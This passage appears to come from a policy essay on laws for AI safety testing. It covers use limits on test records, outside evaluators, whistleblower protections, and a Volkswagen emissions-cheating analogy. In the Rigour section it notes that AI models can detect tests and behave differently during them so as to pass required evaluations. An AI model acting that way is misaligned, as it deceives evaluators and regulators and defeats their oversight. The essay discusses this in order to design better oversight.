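So only the hospital-style privilege clearly protects a developer that found a danger and ignored it. That makes the conditions in the other schemes sensible, but they also weaken the incentive to test for faults that nobody knows how to fix.

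A use limit can have a large effect on a developer that does fix its faults. In the earlier example, a developer faced a $40 million loss if officials obtained the record, so it expected to lose $3 million by testing when disclosure was certain. If $25 million of the $40 million was fines and a use limit removed them, the developer would expect to gain $2 million by testing. The family in that case could still claim damages.

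### Rigour, outside evaluators and whistleblowers

A duty to test cannot by itself stop developers from choosing attacks that their models can easily withstand, even if it sets a minimum number of attacks or hours of testing. A detailed standard also goes out of date quickly and gives developers little reason to look for dangers it does not mention.

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed the required American emissions tests for years because their software recognised the test and cut pollution during it. Researchers at West Virginia University found the problem in 2014 by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads, where one model emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. AI models can sometimes detect that they are being tested too, so a model could pass a required evaluation by behaving differently during it, even if its developer did not intend to cheat.

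Like the university, outside evaluators can choose a test that the developer did not design. They can also repeat some of the developer's tests to see whether the results match. But they have to know where to look, and they need access that the developer may control. They may also be lenient to win developers' business, as critics of Anthropic's draft bill fear.

Employees know things that evaluators don't, such as whether a manager cut a test short or told the team to leave out the worst result. SB 53 protects staff who work on serious safety risks from retaliation by frontier developers if they report a substantial danger to the authorities. It also requires the largest developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. Since August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal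 bill from 2025, would protect workers across the United States.

These laws work best when there is something definite to report. An engineer who sees a colleague delete a failed test can describe a likely violation, but one who thinks the red team should have tried harder may not be able to name a broken rule unless the developer had to write down its test plan in advance. The engineer, and later an investigator, could then compare what the developer promised to test with what it did.
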